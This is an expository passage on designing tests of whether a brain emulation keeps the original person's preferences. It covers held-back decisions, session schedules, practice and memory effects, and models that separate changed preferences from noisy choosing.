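Records such as bank statements can test an emulation only if someone can score its answers against them. One way is to hold back a set of the person's real decisions, describe each situation afresh, and ask the emulation what it would do.

1. Before the scan, an assistant draws decisions at random from the records, for example from all payments over £50 and all emails in which somebody asked the original for a favour. The original doesn't choose them.
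2. The assistant describes each situation as it stood before the decision, including what the original knew and what each option would cost, and changes the names and places.
3. A group of people of similar age and income say what they would do. Decisions on which nearly everyone agrees can only catch gross faults.
4. The original answers half of the descriptions, which shows how well her hypothetical answers reproduce her own past conduct.
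5. The assistant seals the other half for the emulation.

Step 4 is necessary because people don't always do what they say they would, according to the research on real stakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original's answers agree with her past decisions 85% of the time and the comparison group's answers agree with them 65% of the time. If the testers then give the emulation 40 sealed decisions and require 30 matches, a sound emulation would pass 97% of the time and a stranger about 12% of the time.

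An emulation might match the person's decisions about money and work, and so score well overall, but differ on nearly every decision about family. The testers should therefore also count matches by subject.

### When the emulation remembers the decision

The calculation assumes that the emulation has to work out each answer from what it wants now. If it remembers the decision, it can instead report what the original did. For example, the emulation of the woman who turned down the job to stay near her father would recognise her situation in a question about "a man offered a better post 300 miles from his elderly mother". It would answer that he should stay, and would probably do so even if it no longer cared about its father.

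Let m be the share of decisions that the emulation remembers and matches for that reason. For the rest, a sound emulation matches with probability p and a faulty one with probability q. The difference between their expected scores is

(1 − m) × (p − q)

With p = 0.85 and q = 0.65, the expected scores differ by 20 percentage points if the emulation remembers none of the decisions. If it remembers 80% of them, the expected scores are 97% and 93%, and the testers would need six or seven times as many decisions to tell the two apart. If it remembers all of them, both expected scores are 100% and the test measures only memory.

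A record of a past decision is a weaker test if the person remembers the decision, because the emulation can recall what they did instead of choosing afresh. This affects the most valuable records most, since people tend to remember the sacrifices that shaped their lives and forget smaller choices, such as whether they replied to a lifeboat appeal in 2011. The builders of software made from a mindfile can avoid the problem by holding data back, because they decide what goes into it, but nobody can hold a memory back from a brain scan without damaging the emulation.

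Testers can reduce the chance that the emulation answers from memory by choosing small, old decisions and asking after each answer whether the situation seemed familiar. They would score the familiar ones separately, though an emulation may not notice that a half-remembered event is guiding its answer. For big decisions, they could keep the conflict but change the circumstances. If the original gave up money and status to be near someone who needed her, a new case might ask the emulation to choose between a prize she would value and staying with a sick friend. The new case has no past decision to compare with, so the original has to answer similar cases before the scan.

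Habits test more than an emulation's memory, because continuing one takes effort. An emulation that remembers ringing its brother every Sunday still has to ring him to keep the habit up. If the log shows 46 calls in the original's last year and the emulation makes three in its first, the testers have found a change they could have missed by testing only its memory, although the cause might be its new circumstances rather than a fault.

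### What the record leaves out

Different everyday records leave out different things. Gladstone and colleagues distinguish identity claims, which people make to be seen, from behavioural residues, which they leave behind without meaning to. A Facebook page consists mostly of identity claims, and a bank statement mostly of behavioural residues. Bank statements miss cash spending, unpaid help and anything a partner paid for, and those from a shared account may show the partner's taste in restaurants.

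Missing entries are especially easy to misread. A man whose messages never mention his son may have quarrelled with him, or may live in the same house. The original can explain such gaps before the scan, and testers should write down the explanation at the time. They should also note each item's audience, because a letter to a bank manager and a letter to a lover are not equally good evidence of what somebody cared about.

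The original has every right to leave private matters, such as an affair or a gambling debt, out of the collection. But the testers must be told that something is missing, even if they never learn what, or they may treat the emulation's behaviour in that area as new.

### Other people's privacy

The original can consent to the use of her own records, but her messages also describe her sister's divorce and a friend's diagnosis, and neither the sister nor the friend agreed to take part in a test. The assistant could ask them for permission, keep only the original's side of a conversation, or write the decision descriptions and then destroy the messages. The last option protects people best, but nobody can later check whether a description was fair, so a second person should compare each one with its source before the assistant destroys the messages.

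The collection would also be dangerous to the emulation. Gladstone and colleagues warn that firms could use personality predictions to find people with little self-control and aim gambling adverts at them. Anyone with a full record of an emulation's past choices, debts and attachments would know much about how to manipulate it. Kosinski, one of the researchers on the Facebook study, told Stanford News that he hoped users would get "full control over their digital footprints". Giving an emulation full control would conflict with the test, since it could read the sealed decisions before answering the same questions. A trustee could hold the material until testing ends and then give the emulation its own records. The informants' reports would stay sealed if the testers had promised confidentiality.

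## Planning the sessions and guarding against rehearsal and faking

A baseline battery with all the tasks suggested so far would take about ten hours. That is too long for one sitting, and the testers need several sessions anyway. But people get used to a test with repetition, and the emulation would remember every session the original sat. The testers therefore have to collect enough answers without making the tasks too familiar.

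### An eight-month schedule

One workable plan has eight visits. The first seven are four weeks apart. The scan is about twelve weeks after the seventh visit, and the eighth, a short one, is in the week before the scan.

| Part of the session | Visits | Minutes per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about sleep, mood, pain, meals and medicines | 1 to 8 | 5 |
| Choices between money now and money later | 1 to 8 | 5 |
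| Six sliders, for a stranger and for a named friend | 1 to 8 | 5 |
| Tests of memory, attention and comprehension | 1 to 7 | 15 |
| Lottery lists and self-ratings of risk | 1 to 7 | 8 |
| Dividing £20 among charities | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 28 moral dilemmas, with confidence ratings | 1 to 7 | 20 |
| Ultimatum and trust games and the Danish list of 14 choices | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 15 |
| Questionnaires on values, morality and politics | 2, 4, 6 | 15 |
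| Descriptions of the original's own past decisions | 3 to 6 | 10 |
| Lottery list for large real prizes, reasons for the dilemma answers, sliders answered as an ideal self | 7 | 25 |
| Questions about recent changes in life and outlook | 8 | 5 |

The longest visit is the seventh, at 100 minutes, and the total is 10 hours 10 minutes before breaks.

The first visit is for practice and doesn't count towards the baseline, and it should use dilemmas from outside the battery. Each of the other full visits uses 28 dilemmas, of which 12 stay the same and 16 alternate between two sets. Together these cover the 44 dilemmas in the trimmed CNI battery.

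Six scored visits are a compromise. With six, a single emulation score would have to differ from the original's average by about 2.8 times the original's own spread between sessions to stand out, compared with 3.6 times after four visits. Eight visits would only lower the threshold to 2.5. The four-week gap between visits gives a cold or a quarrel time to pass and makes it harder to remember earlier answers.

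A weekly question by phone would fill the gaps between visits. Luken, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, asked people how long they would wait to get $100 instead of a smaller sum today. Discount rates from seven such questions correlated at 0.71 over about six months in 97 adults. If the smaller sum is $50, the answer is 1/k, which is about 370 days for the woman from the earlier example. The study's scale stopped at 52 weeks, just short of that, so testers should set the range of their own scale after the practice visit.

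### Letting each answer choose the next question

Adaptive testing uses a person's answers so far to choose the question that should reveal the most. Suppose the software starts with four equally likely discount rates and can offer either £95 or £57 now against £100 in 180 days:

| Possible rate (k per day) | What £100 in 180 days is worth now | If offered £95 now | If offered £57 now |
|---|---|---|---|
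| 0.0005 | £92 | Take it | Wait |
| 0.002 | £74 | Take it | Wait |
| 0.008 | £41 | Take it | Take it |
| 0.03 | £16 | Take it | Take it |

The first offer is useless because the person would give the same answer at every rate. The answer to the second rules out half of the rates. If the person waits, an offer of £82 would separate the two that remain. Real software covers many more rates and allows for mistakes, so an answer only makes some rates less likely.

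*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with the older halving procedure described earlier. At each of two visits about a month apart, 58 students completed both methods twice, making 42 choices each time. Two adaptive runs within a visit agreed at 0.96 on the first visit and 0.98 on the second, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 for the older procedure. On the first visit, the adaptive runs passed 0.9 after seven choices, while the older procedure had not reached it after 42. Among 35 patients in treatment for addiction and 808 online workers, the adaptive method needed 11 choices to reach that level.

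Those figures measure agreement between tests taken minutes apart. Between the two visits, agreement levelled off at about 0.8 after ten choices. The remaining disagreement probably came from differences between the days, which better questions can't remove. Adaptive testing therefore saves time within a session but can't replace several sessions.

Adaptive testing also has drawbacks. The most informative questions are close calls, which are tiring, so Ahn and colleagues mixed in easy ones. An adaptive test would also give the original and the emulation different sums and delays, which can change their answers. The battery could therefore start with 20 adaptive choices, then give everyone the same 30 fixed choices in every session. At about six seconds a choice, all 50 would take about five minutes.

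### How practice changes the answers

Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people do seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. With practice, people discounted delayed money less, took more risks with lotteries and chose less randomly in both tasks. In the researchers' model, practice accounted for about half of the variation over time in risk attitudes and a fifth of that in discount rates. The effects remained when the researchers left out the first session, so one practice visit won't remove them.

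Schurr and colleagues found that practice effects followed a power law, so practice matters less with each session. For example, if the remaining effect shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, the change from the first session to the second is about twelve times the change from the seventh to the eighth. Testers should therefore give most weight to the original's later sessions.

Generosity may fall more sharply. Students on average played the taking games described earlier more selfishly each time, and Brosig-Koch and colleagues report that 28 of the 35 never reduced the amount they took from one wave to the next. *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, a study mainly about finger length, found that students gave away 32.4% of €5 in a dictator game and 17.8% seven months later. The two decisions correlated at 0.33. These students had started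 a degree together, so they may also have got to know one another in between.

*Does Experience Affect Fairness and Reciprocity in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) compared 67 people who had taken part in at least 15 experiments with 67 who had taken part in one to five. The two groups did not differ significantly in dictator, ultimatum, trust or prisoner's dilemma games. But everyone in the less experienced group had already been to a laboratory, so any early drop in generosity could have happened before the comparison. People who keep coming back may also have differed from the others from the start. The study makes a steady decline in generosity over dozens of sessions less likely, but the first few sessions could still change how people behave.

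### Hunger, stress and medicines

Each visit starts with five minutes of questions because temporary conditions can change a person's choices. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* compared the same people with and without fasting, and found that they discounted delayed rewards more when they had fasted. The original should therefore eat at about the same time before each visit. Luken and colleagues cite a study in which people's discounting peaked four to six hours after they used alcohol or cannabis, so testers need to ask about the whole day.

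Acute stress seems to have little effect, on average, on how people choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments with 1,097 people. Most of the experiments made volunteers give a speech or put a hand in very cold water. Stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations more impatient, but the 95% interval ran from 0.57 more impatient to 0.20 more patient. Without one outlying study, the difference was 0.03. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain, so stress may make some people more impatient and others more patient. Two drug experiments cited in the paper suggest that the body's stress chemicals may also have opposing effects. One found that hydrocortisone, a form of the hormone cortisol, made people favour smaller, sooner rewards.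 The other linked the rise in blood pressure after yohimbine, which increases the action of noradrenaline, to more far-sighted choices.

In Schurr and colleagues' study, people in a better mood made more random choices about delayed money but fewer random errors on the go/no-go task. Mood could therefore affect both what the original person chooses and how consistent they look.

Testers should postpone a visit if the original has a fever or a hangover, but not for an ordinary bad day. If they tested only on good days, they would underestimate how much the original normally varies and be too quick to find fault with the emulation.

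### The last weeks before the scan

The twelve-week gap between the main baseline and the scan avoids the final weeks, when the original may be saying goodbye to people in case the scan fails and giving away things they don't expect to need. They might be unusually generous, or too frightened to read a dilemma properly. The stress experiments are a poor guide to those weeks because they tested choices within two hours of a brief stressor, mostly in groups of healthy people with average ages between 19 and 28.

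A dying person's last sessions could be even less typical. Someone who expects to live for four months has a good reason to refuse £100 promised in a year's time, however patient they used to be. Pain and tiredness make it harder to concentrate. Doctors often prescribe steroids to people with advanced cancer, and these may affect choices as hydrocortisone did in the experiment. If the emulation ran without the drug's effects, it might match the sessions from before the illness better than those from the final month. Testers who used only the final month's sessions could mistake the mismatch for a fault in the emulation.

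But technicians would scan the brain as it was at the end of the person's life. If a man made up with his son during his illness and stopped caring about his business, a faithful emulation should show both changes. The short eighth visit could pick up such changes. The testers should keep results from that visit out of the main average, and they shouldn't be alarmed if the emulation's answers fall between those from the earlier sessions and those from the last one.

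Someone with two months to live can't follow the full schedule. One practice visit and four weekly sessions of about 35 minutes could cover the questions about health, a short cognitive test, the discounting task, the sliders and the 12 repeated dilemmas. Recording a first series while the person is well would be much better.

### An emulation that remembers the test

An emulation could repeat the original's choices from memory, just as it could repeat old questionnaire answers. If it remembers setting the sliders to equal shares, it could set them that way again even if it had lost all concern for strangers.

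People seem to forget most individual answers fairly quickly. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) found that 60% of people could reproduce an earlier answer after about 20 minutes. They estimated that only 17% did so from memory, and the others had presumably reached the same answer again or guessed correctly. A task meant to interfere with memory didn't do so. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) found that most people couldn't remember their answers after four months, and those who got them wrong were usually off by only one point on the scale. Extreme answers were easier to remember. In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2022) found that people remembered answers about their behaviour best and answers about their beliefs worst.

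The original would see some questions six times and would probably remember them better than the people in these surveys did. Time in storage wouldn't weaken those memories. If technicians kept the brain for ten years before starting the emulation, the seventh visit would still seem twelve weeks old to it. Restarting the emulation from a saved state could remove its memory of its own tests, but not its memory of the original's tests.

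Remembered habits are a bigger problem than remembered answers. A woman could forget every slider position she chose and still remember that she always shares equally. The main defences deal with these two kinds of memory differently.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel items, with the same structure but new names and amounts | Repeating a remembered answer | Following a remembered rule, such as "share equally" |
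| Sealed items that the original never sees | Any memory of the question | A remembered rule, or a bad prediction of what the original would have chosen |
| Many small, close choices | Memorising the answers | A rough imitation in the right direction |
| Disguised measures | Deliberate acting | A real change, if there are too few observations |

Parallel items need to differ by more than a light edit. *Mapping between EQ‐5D‐3L and EQ‐5D‐5L* describes a survey in which people received two nearly identical versions of a health questionnaire. Interviewers judged that about 23% of those under 35 and about half of those aged 60 and over noticed the repetition.

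Sealed items have no earlier answer to compare with, so testers have to predict one. The woman with a discount rate of 0.0027 should prefer £80 in 60 days to £60 now, because the £80 is worth about £69 to her. An emulation whose rate had risen to 0.01 would value it at £50 and take the £60. Before relying on such predictions, testers could use the first five scored visits to predict the original's answers to some new questions at the last scored visit. The errors would show how much disagreement to allow between the emulation's answers and the predictions. Such predictions should work better for choices about money than for dilemmas, where the details of a story matter more.

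Close choices about money are hard to fake, since the emulation would have to remember its old rate and do a calculation for each choice. Concern for others is much easier to fake, because "be kind" is a simple rule, so disguised measures could help most there. For example, another participant could ask for help with a puzzle during a break, and the testers could record how long the original helps and, later, how long the emulation does. The original and the emulation would both have to agree in advance to some unannounced observations, and the testers would have to wait until all the testing was over before saying which ones they were. Each disguised situation would probably work only once or twice.

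### Reasons to give false answers

The original may want to leave a flattering record. A man who is ashamed of being stingy might answer as the generous person he hopes his emulation will be. An accurate emulation would then give away less than the baseline predicts and look faulty. Testers should explain this to him before the first visit, since it gives him a strong reason to be honest. They should also promise that his family won't see his answers.

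The emulation may have more to gain from pretending. If it must pass to keep running, inherit the house or live with its family, it has a strong reason to imitate the original. Where they can, the testers should avoid making these things depend on the result. They also shouldn't tell the emulation its scores between sessions, or it could learn which answers to change.

Consistency checks like those in the lottery list and the sliders catch careless answers and clumsy lies. Ahn and colleagues excluded 71 of 808 online workers for making very inconsistent choices. But someone who decides to share equally and does so every time will pass all these checks.

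Testers could also look for answers that are too consistent. In the kidney study, people chose their usual patient in about 87% of repeats of the difficult pairs. At that rate, a person would choose their usual patient in all of 12 repeats nearly one time in five, but in all of 40 repeats only about once in 260. An emulation that never wavered over 40 difficult choices might be reciting a rule, or it might have had more practice, which made people's choices about money less random in the 12-week study.

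A more direct check is to record how the original pretends. At the seventh visit, after answering honestly, the original could set the sliders again as their ideal self would. If the emulation's settings are closer to this second set than to the honest one, the testers should look more closely at what it does when it doesn't know that anyone is measuring its generosity.

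## Telling a changed preference from noisier choosing

If the emulation chooses the larger, later sum less often than the original did, it may have become less patient, or it may want the same things as before but choose more erratically. Reduced patience would suggest a motivational error, while more erratic choosing more often points to a cognitive one. Some difference in randomness is likely even in a sound emulation, since Schurr and colleagues found that practice made people's choices about money less random. The testers therefore need to measure what someone wants separately from how reliably they act on it.

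### A rule with two numbers

The hyperbolic formula gives the value of a delayed reward to a person, but not how often the person will choose it. Analysts usually add the softmax rule, which turns the gap between two values into a probability:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (value of waiting − value of the money now)))

The discount rate k in the first value is the preference parameter. The number b measures choice noise, and a larger b means less noise. (Some researchers use the inverse, so that a larger number means more noise.) If b is 0, the person picks each option half the time. If b is 1 per dollar, they pick an option worth $1 more to them 73% of the time, and one worth $3 more 95% of the time. The value of b depends on the unit of money, which is another reason to keep the currency the same.

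Suppose an original with k = 0.01 per day and b = 1 chooses between $20 now and $30 in 30 days. The delayed $30 is worth 30 / 1.3 = $23.08 to them, $3.08 more than the $20, so they wait about 96% of the time. Their emulation waits only 65% of the time. Either a changed preference or noisier choosing would produce that figure, and only the emulation's choices on other offers can show which it is.

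| Offered against $20 now | Original (k = 0.01, b = 1) | Noisier emulation (k = 0.01, b = 0.2) | Less patient emulation (k = 0.015, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 in 30 days | 96% wait | 65% | 65% |
| $30 in 50 days | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| $30 in 90 days | 1.5% | 30% | under 0.1% |

(The last column uses a k of 0.0152, rounded.) The noisier emulation waits less often than the original for the 30-day reward and more often for the 90-day one. Noise moves the chance of waiting towards 50%, whether the original usually waits or usually doesn't, while a changed preference moves it in the same direction for every offer. With ten 90-day offers, the noisier emulation would have a 97% chance of waiting at least once, and the less patient one would have a chance of less than 1%.

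The same reasoning works without a discount formula. In the earlier example of moral dilemmas, the original acted in 7 of 10 cases where acting would save the student and spread only cramps, and the emulation acted in 3. Noisier choosing could bring 7 down towards 5, but only luck could take it below 5, so the drop to 3 indicates a changed preference and not just less consistency.

### Lists that make noise look like caution

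If every item lies on one side of a person's indifference point, noise can only push the score one way. Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, illustrate this with two imaginary people, Ann and Beth, who have identical attitudes to risk. Ann never makes a mistake, while Beth sometimes chooses at random. If Beth does so with probability e on each row of a ten-row lottery list, and Ann makes s safe choices, Beth will on average make

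s + e × (5 − s)

safe choices. Suppose e is 0.2. On a list where Ann makes two safe choices, Beth averages 2.6 and looks more cautious. On a list where Ann makes seven, Beth averages 6.6 and looks bolder.

The researchers built two such lists and gave them, about a year apart, to adults from the general Danish population. Each row offered a choice between a safe coin flip, with two similar prizes, and a risky one, with a large and a tiny prize. People who cared only about the average payoff would make two safe choices on the first list and five on the second, and moderately cautious people would make more. Participants had also taken a test of 20 reasoning puzzles. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073 among 1,756 people) but more on the second (0.114 among 1,142). The correlations are small, but they can't both reflect a real link between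 intelligence and caution.

Andersson and colleagues then fitted a choice model to both lists together. When they let only risk aversion vary with the puzzle score, people with higher scores appeared less risk-averse. Once they let noise vary with the score too, that link disappeared, and people with higher scores chose less noisily.

Slightly worse concentration could similarly make an emulation's preferences appear to have changed. If the original made six safe choices on the Holt and Laury list, noise alone would move the emulation towards five, and the testers might think it had become more willing to take risks. Extra rows near the original's switching point help to measure risk aversion precisely but provide poor evidence about noise. The battery should therefore include some lottery lists on which the original switches early and some on which they switch late.

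### When the standard rule ranks people wrongly

Even with balanced lists, the softmax rule can fail when analysts apply it to gambles. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) compares $5 for certain with a gamble that has a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. Someone should prefer the gamble only if their risk aversion, ρ, is below 0.19. The more risk-averse a person is, the less often a sensible rule should predict that they gamble. But the softmax rule, with b = 1, gives the middle column below.

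| Risk aversion (ρ) | Chance of gambling, noise added to the values | Chance of gambling, noise added to ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 22% |
| 1 | 23% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 39% | under 0.1% |

Under the standard rule, a very cautious person gambles more often than a mildly cautious one. A high ρ in the formula for the value of money makes additional dollars worth very little, so the calculated values of the two options move closer together even as the person's preference for the safe one gets stronger. The softmax rule turns that small gap into near-indifference. As ρ increases, the chance of gambling falls until ρ reaches about 0.75, then rises. An analyst who sees someone gamble 25% of the time can't tell whether their ρ is 0.5 or about 1.2.

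Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles that differ in riskiness, provided neither is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. It occurs with all the usual formulas for the value of money, and also when the noise is normally distributed. The problem gets worse as the prizes grow. When Holt and Laury's prizes are multiplied by a thousand, the turning point for the row with a 60% chance of the higher prize is a ρ of 0.56, not far above the 0.41 at which the two options are equally attractive.

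Their remedy is to put the noise on the preference itself. On each choice, the person's ρ lands somewhere around its usual value, and they gamble if it falls below the value ρ* at which the two options are equal:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (ρ* − ρ)))

Here λ has the same role as b. In the last column of the table, which uses λ = 4 and ρ* = 0.19, the chance of gambling now falls steadily as ρ rises. When the two rules were applied to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 under the standard rule and 0.75 under the alternative. Among the most cautious participants, the figures were 1.46 and 1.87. So the standard rule would understate the change most in an emulation that had become extremely cautious.

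This problem affects patience less. When the smaller sum is available immediately, as in the worked example, its value doesn't depend on k, so a higher k always lowers the chance of waiting. If both payments lie in the future, a high k shrinks both values, and raising it further can increase the chance of waiting, though usually only at implausibly high rates. In the same data the two methods gave almost identical discount rates, 0.27 and 0.26 a year. Testers can therefore use softmax for choices between money now and money later, but should add the noise to ρ for the lottery lists, especially the one with large real prizes.

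### Distraction and hurry

Experiments that impair people's thinking give some idea of how a mild cognitive error would affect performance on choice tasks. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, had people choose with and without a second task that kept their memory busy. The three experiments covered gambles, choices between money now and money later, and games with another player. In all three, the second task mainly made choices less consistent and had much less effect on the preferences behind them, both for individuals and in the group averages.

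Other experiments have variously found that mental load makes people more cautious, less cautious or neither. If load adds noise and researchers use lists with different midpoints, we would expect roughly this mixture, although real shifts in preference on some tasks could also contribute.

Time pressure gives a similar result, and the published analysis shows how to separate the explanations. In the first experiment of Olschewski and Rieskamp's *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, 43 people made 240 choices between gambles, half with 30 seconds per choice and half with two seconds. They took the riskier gamble 36% of the time without pressure and 40% with it. This increase alone does not show that time pressure made them more willing to take risks.

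The researchers then fitted a model in which time pressure could change the participants' risk preference, their noise or both. Noise roughly doubled, and the estimated shift in risk preference was close to zero. People had leaned towards the safer gamble, so choosing more randomly moved their choices towards an even split between the gambles, which looked like a taste for risk.

Their second experiment, with 60 people, included some pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. Under time pressure, people chose the worse gamble more often. The rate rose from 3% to 10% when the worse gamble was the riskier one, and from 17% to 22% when it was the safer one. The last row of the Holt and Laury list detects errors in the same way, but there the safer option is the worse one, so the battery should also include a few pairs in which the riskier option is worse.

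Olschewski and Rieskamp also tested whether some people had switched to a shortcut, such as comparing only the lowest prizes. In the first experiment, the estimated share of people using a shortcut rose from 4% to 23%. The second experiment also suggested an increase, but less clearly. A shortcut is neither a new preference nor random choice, and an emulation that used one could badly mislead the testers. For example, if it compared only the sizes of payments and ignored the delays, it would always wait for the larger payment and so appear very patient.

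The participants in these experiments were healthy people, most of them students, under a brief strain. A scanning fault might alter choices in ways that no distraction does. The experiments therefore justify checking for noise before concluding that a preference has changed, but they don't justify assuming that noise explains the different choices.

### Testing the analysis on invented people

Before relying on any fitted k or b, the testers should check that the battery can recover them. They simulate people with known k and b, generate each one's answers to the battery's actual questions, fit the model to those answers and compare the estimates with the true values. This check, called parameter recovery, shows how far the estimates scatter and whether a low b can produce a falsely high estimate of k.

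Lukinova and colleagues did something similar, estimating discount rates and decision noise together from at least 160 choices per student on each task. They then ran simulations to find the highest correlation between tasks that such data could show. Correcting for that ceiling raised their rank correlations by only 0.01 to 0.03, so 160 choices were ample for ranking students by patience. But their model gave each student a single noise level for all three tasks. Such a model would be unsafe here, because a real change in a person's noise would show up as a change in their discount rate.

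Noise is much harder to estimate than patience. Suppose the original answers the three offers in the first table ten times each. By a standard large-sample approximation, the estimate of k would typically be off by about 9% and the estimate of b by about 40%. If the emulation answered the same offers as many times, the testers would detect the rise in k from 0.01 to 0.015 about nine times in ten, but the fivefold drop in b only a little over half the time. These rates are optimistic because they leave out ordinary day-to-day changes.

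Offers near the original's indifference point reveal most about k. Offers the original accepts about 92% or 8% of the time reveal most about b, because a noisy chooser slips on them often enough to notice. Adaptive software that aims only at close calls would therefore measure patience efficiently but measure noise poorly, so the 30 fixed choices in each session should include plenty of fairly easy ones.

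### Fitting the original and the emulation together

After the emulation's sessions, the testers fit one model to all the choices, with a separate shift for each parameter:

ln k = ln k₀ + Δk × E

ln b = ln b₀ + Δb × E

E is 0 for the original's choices and 1 for the emulation's. Δk is the change in patience and Δb the change in consistency. The model should also let k vary a little from one session to the next. Otherwise an ordinary, temporary shift in the emulation's patience could count as a lasting change.

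The testers then compare four accounts. In one, nothing changed, so both shifts are zero. In the others, preference changed, noise changed, or both did. An account with more free numbers always fits at least as well, so the comparison has to charge for them. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of extra parameters and L is the probability of the observed answers under the best-fitting version of the account. The account with the lowest AIC is selected. The table shows two invented emulations of an original whose values are k = 0.01 and b = 1. Each emulation received the 30-day offer 20 times and the 90-day offer 20 times. For simplicity, the example treats the original's values as known exactly.

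| Account | Extra parameters | AIC if it waits 13 and 6 times | AIC if it waits 13 and 0 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 | 96.0 | 45.5 |
| Preference changed | 1 | 94.9 | 27.9 |
| Noise changed | 1 | 52.3 | 35.9 |
| Both changed | 2 | 54.3 | 29.9 |

For the emulation that waits 6 times for the 90-day reward, "noise changed" is by far the best account, and allowing a change in preference as well adds nothing. For the one that never waits 90 days, "preference changed" is the best account, but "both changed" is only two points behind, so we can't rule out some change in noise too. With the 30-day offers alone, "preference changed" and "noise changed" would have tied.

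Real sessions should use many different sums and delays, because people notice when they are asked the same question 20 times. Testers should also repeat the comparison with other assumptions about noise. Olschewski and Rieskamp tried three, including one in which people make mistakes equally often on easy and hard choices, and reached the same conclusion each time.

### What one person's data can't settle

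With only one original and one emulation, there is no group data to make the estimates more stable. A hierarchical model could use a typical noise level from other people, which is reasonable for the original. But a faulty emulation may not resemble people in general, so using that noise level for the emulation assumes part of what is being tested.

Errors in the choice model also show up as noise. If the original's discounting follows the hyperbolic curve and the emulation's follows a different one, fitting both with the same formula will lower the emulation's b, even though its choices may be perfectly orderly. Testers should look at which offers the emulation answers unexpectedly. Softmax predicts unexpected answers scattered among the close calls, while a cluster at long delays suggests that the emulation now treats long waits differently.

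Changing preferences can also look like noise. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, cite a finding by Meier and Sprenger that people made the same choice in 73% of pairs of identical offers a year apart. That rate would result if everyone had a fixed preference and chose their usual option 84% of the time, but it could also result if most people were quite consistent and some had truly changed. Repeating a few offers within a session distinguishes these cases better, since patience is unlikely to change in ten minutes. If the emulation contradicts itself within sessions more than the original did, its choosing is noisier. If it is consistent within each session but not between them, its preferences are probably changing.

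The hardest case is an emulation that has stopped caring much about money. Softmax multiplies the difference in value by b, so halving the value of every sum has exactly the same effect as halving b. An emulation that finds all rewards half as attractive would look noisier because of its motivation, so a lower b does not by itself show a cognitive error. If the emulation does well on the memory and comprehension tests but chooses between sums of money almost at random, the testers should suspect that money has lost its appeal. Giving it choices between other things the original cared about would show whether the loss is general.

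### Preferences made partly of imprecision

Softmax assumes that a person values each option accurately and then chooses somewhat randomly. Some economists, including Khaw, Li and Woodford, and Enke and Graeber, think that valuation itself is imprecise and that apparent preferences partly reflect this. A man may turn down a fair gamble because he has only a rough sense of what it is worth and tends to underestimate it. He would consistently look risk-averse even though he doesn't mind risk.

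Olschewski's doctoral thesis, *Psychological and cognitive foundations of economics* (2018), reports two experiments comparing how people estimated numbers with how they priced lotteries. The distortions were similar in both, so some of what an economist would record as an attitude to risk may be a habit of misjudging quantities. The comparison doesn't show how much of it is, or whether the same holds for patience and generosity.

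So a fault in the emulation's sense of number could shift ρ or k in one direction, and testers using model comparison would conclude that a preference had changed. Adding a number-estimation task to the cognitive part of each baseline session would help. If the emulation misjudges quantities differently from the original, and its lottery choices have shifted in the matching direction, testers can try a cognitive explanation before a motivational one. A more accurate sense of number would also count as a departure, because if someone's caution came partly from misjudging the odds, their emulation should misjudge them in the same way.

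## Checking that the battery would notice a fault of motivation

A battery could give steady scores and separate preference from noise, yet still miss a motivational error. Testers can check for this by giving its tasks to people whose motives have changed but whose reasoning is largely intact. Their choices should differ from other people's by enough to detect in a single person. Patients with damage to certain parts of the brain fit this description best, but people with addictions or depression and volunteers in drug experiments are also useful. Failing to detect the changes in these people would be a serious warning, but even a battery that detected them might miss a fault in an emulation, because a scanning fault might spread across the brain in a way that no injury does.

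### Patients who still know the rules

The most useful cases are people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews this research and describes two famous patients. Phineas Gage became profane and showed little regard for his companions after an iron rod passed through his head, though his memory seemed as good as ever. A man known as EVR kept his basic intellectual abilities but could spend hours choosing a restaurant, and he lost his savings in a partnership that his family and friends had warned him against. An emulation with a similar fault might pass most of the cognitive tests that Linssen and Koene list.

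Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six vmPFC patients had IQs from 84 to 143 and normal verbal comprehension. Based on interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist rated five of them as having a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

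Twenty-one of the scenarios involved harming somebody directly. Eight of these were easy, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and the patients refused every time, like nearly everyone else. The other 13 were hard, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. On those, the patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times the healthy group's and 5.4 times the other patients'. The groups did not differ significantly on less direct harms or on scenarios with no moral content.

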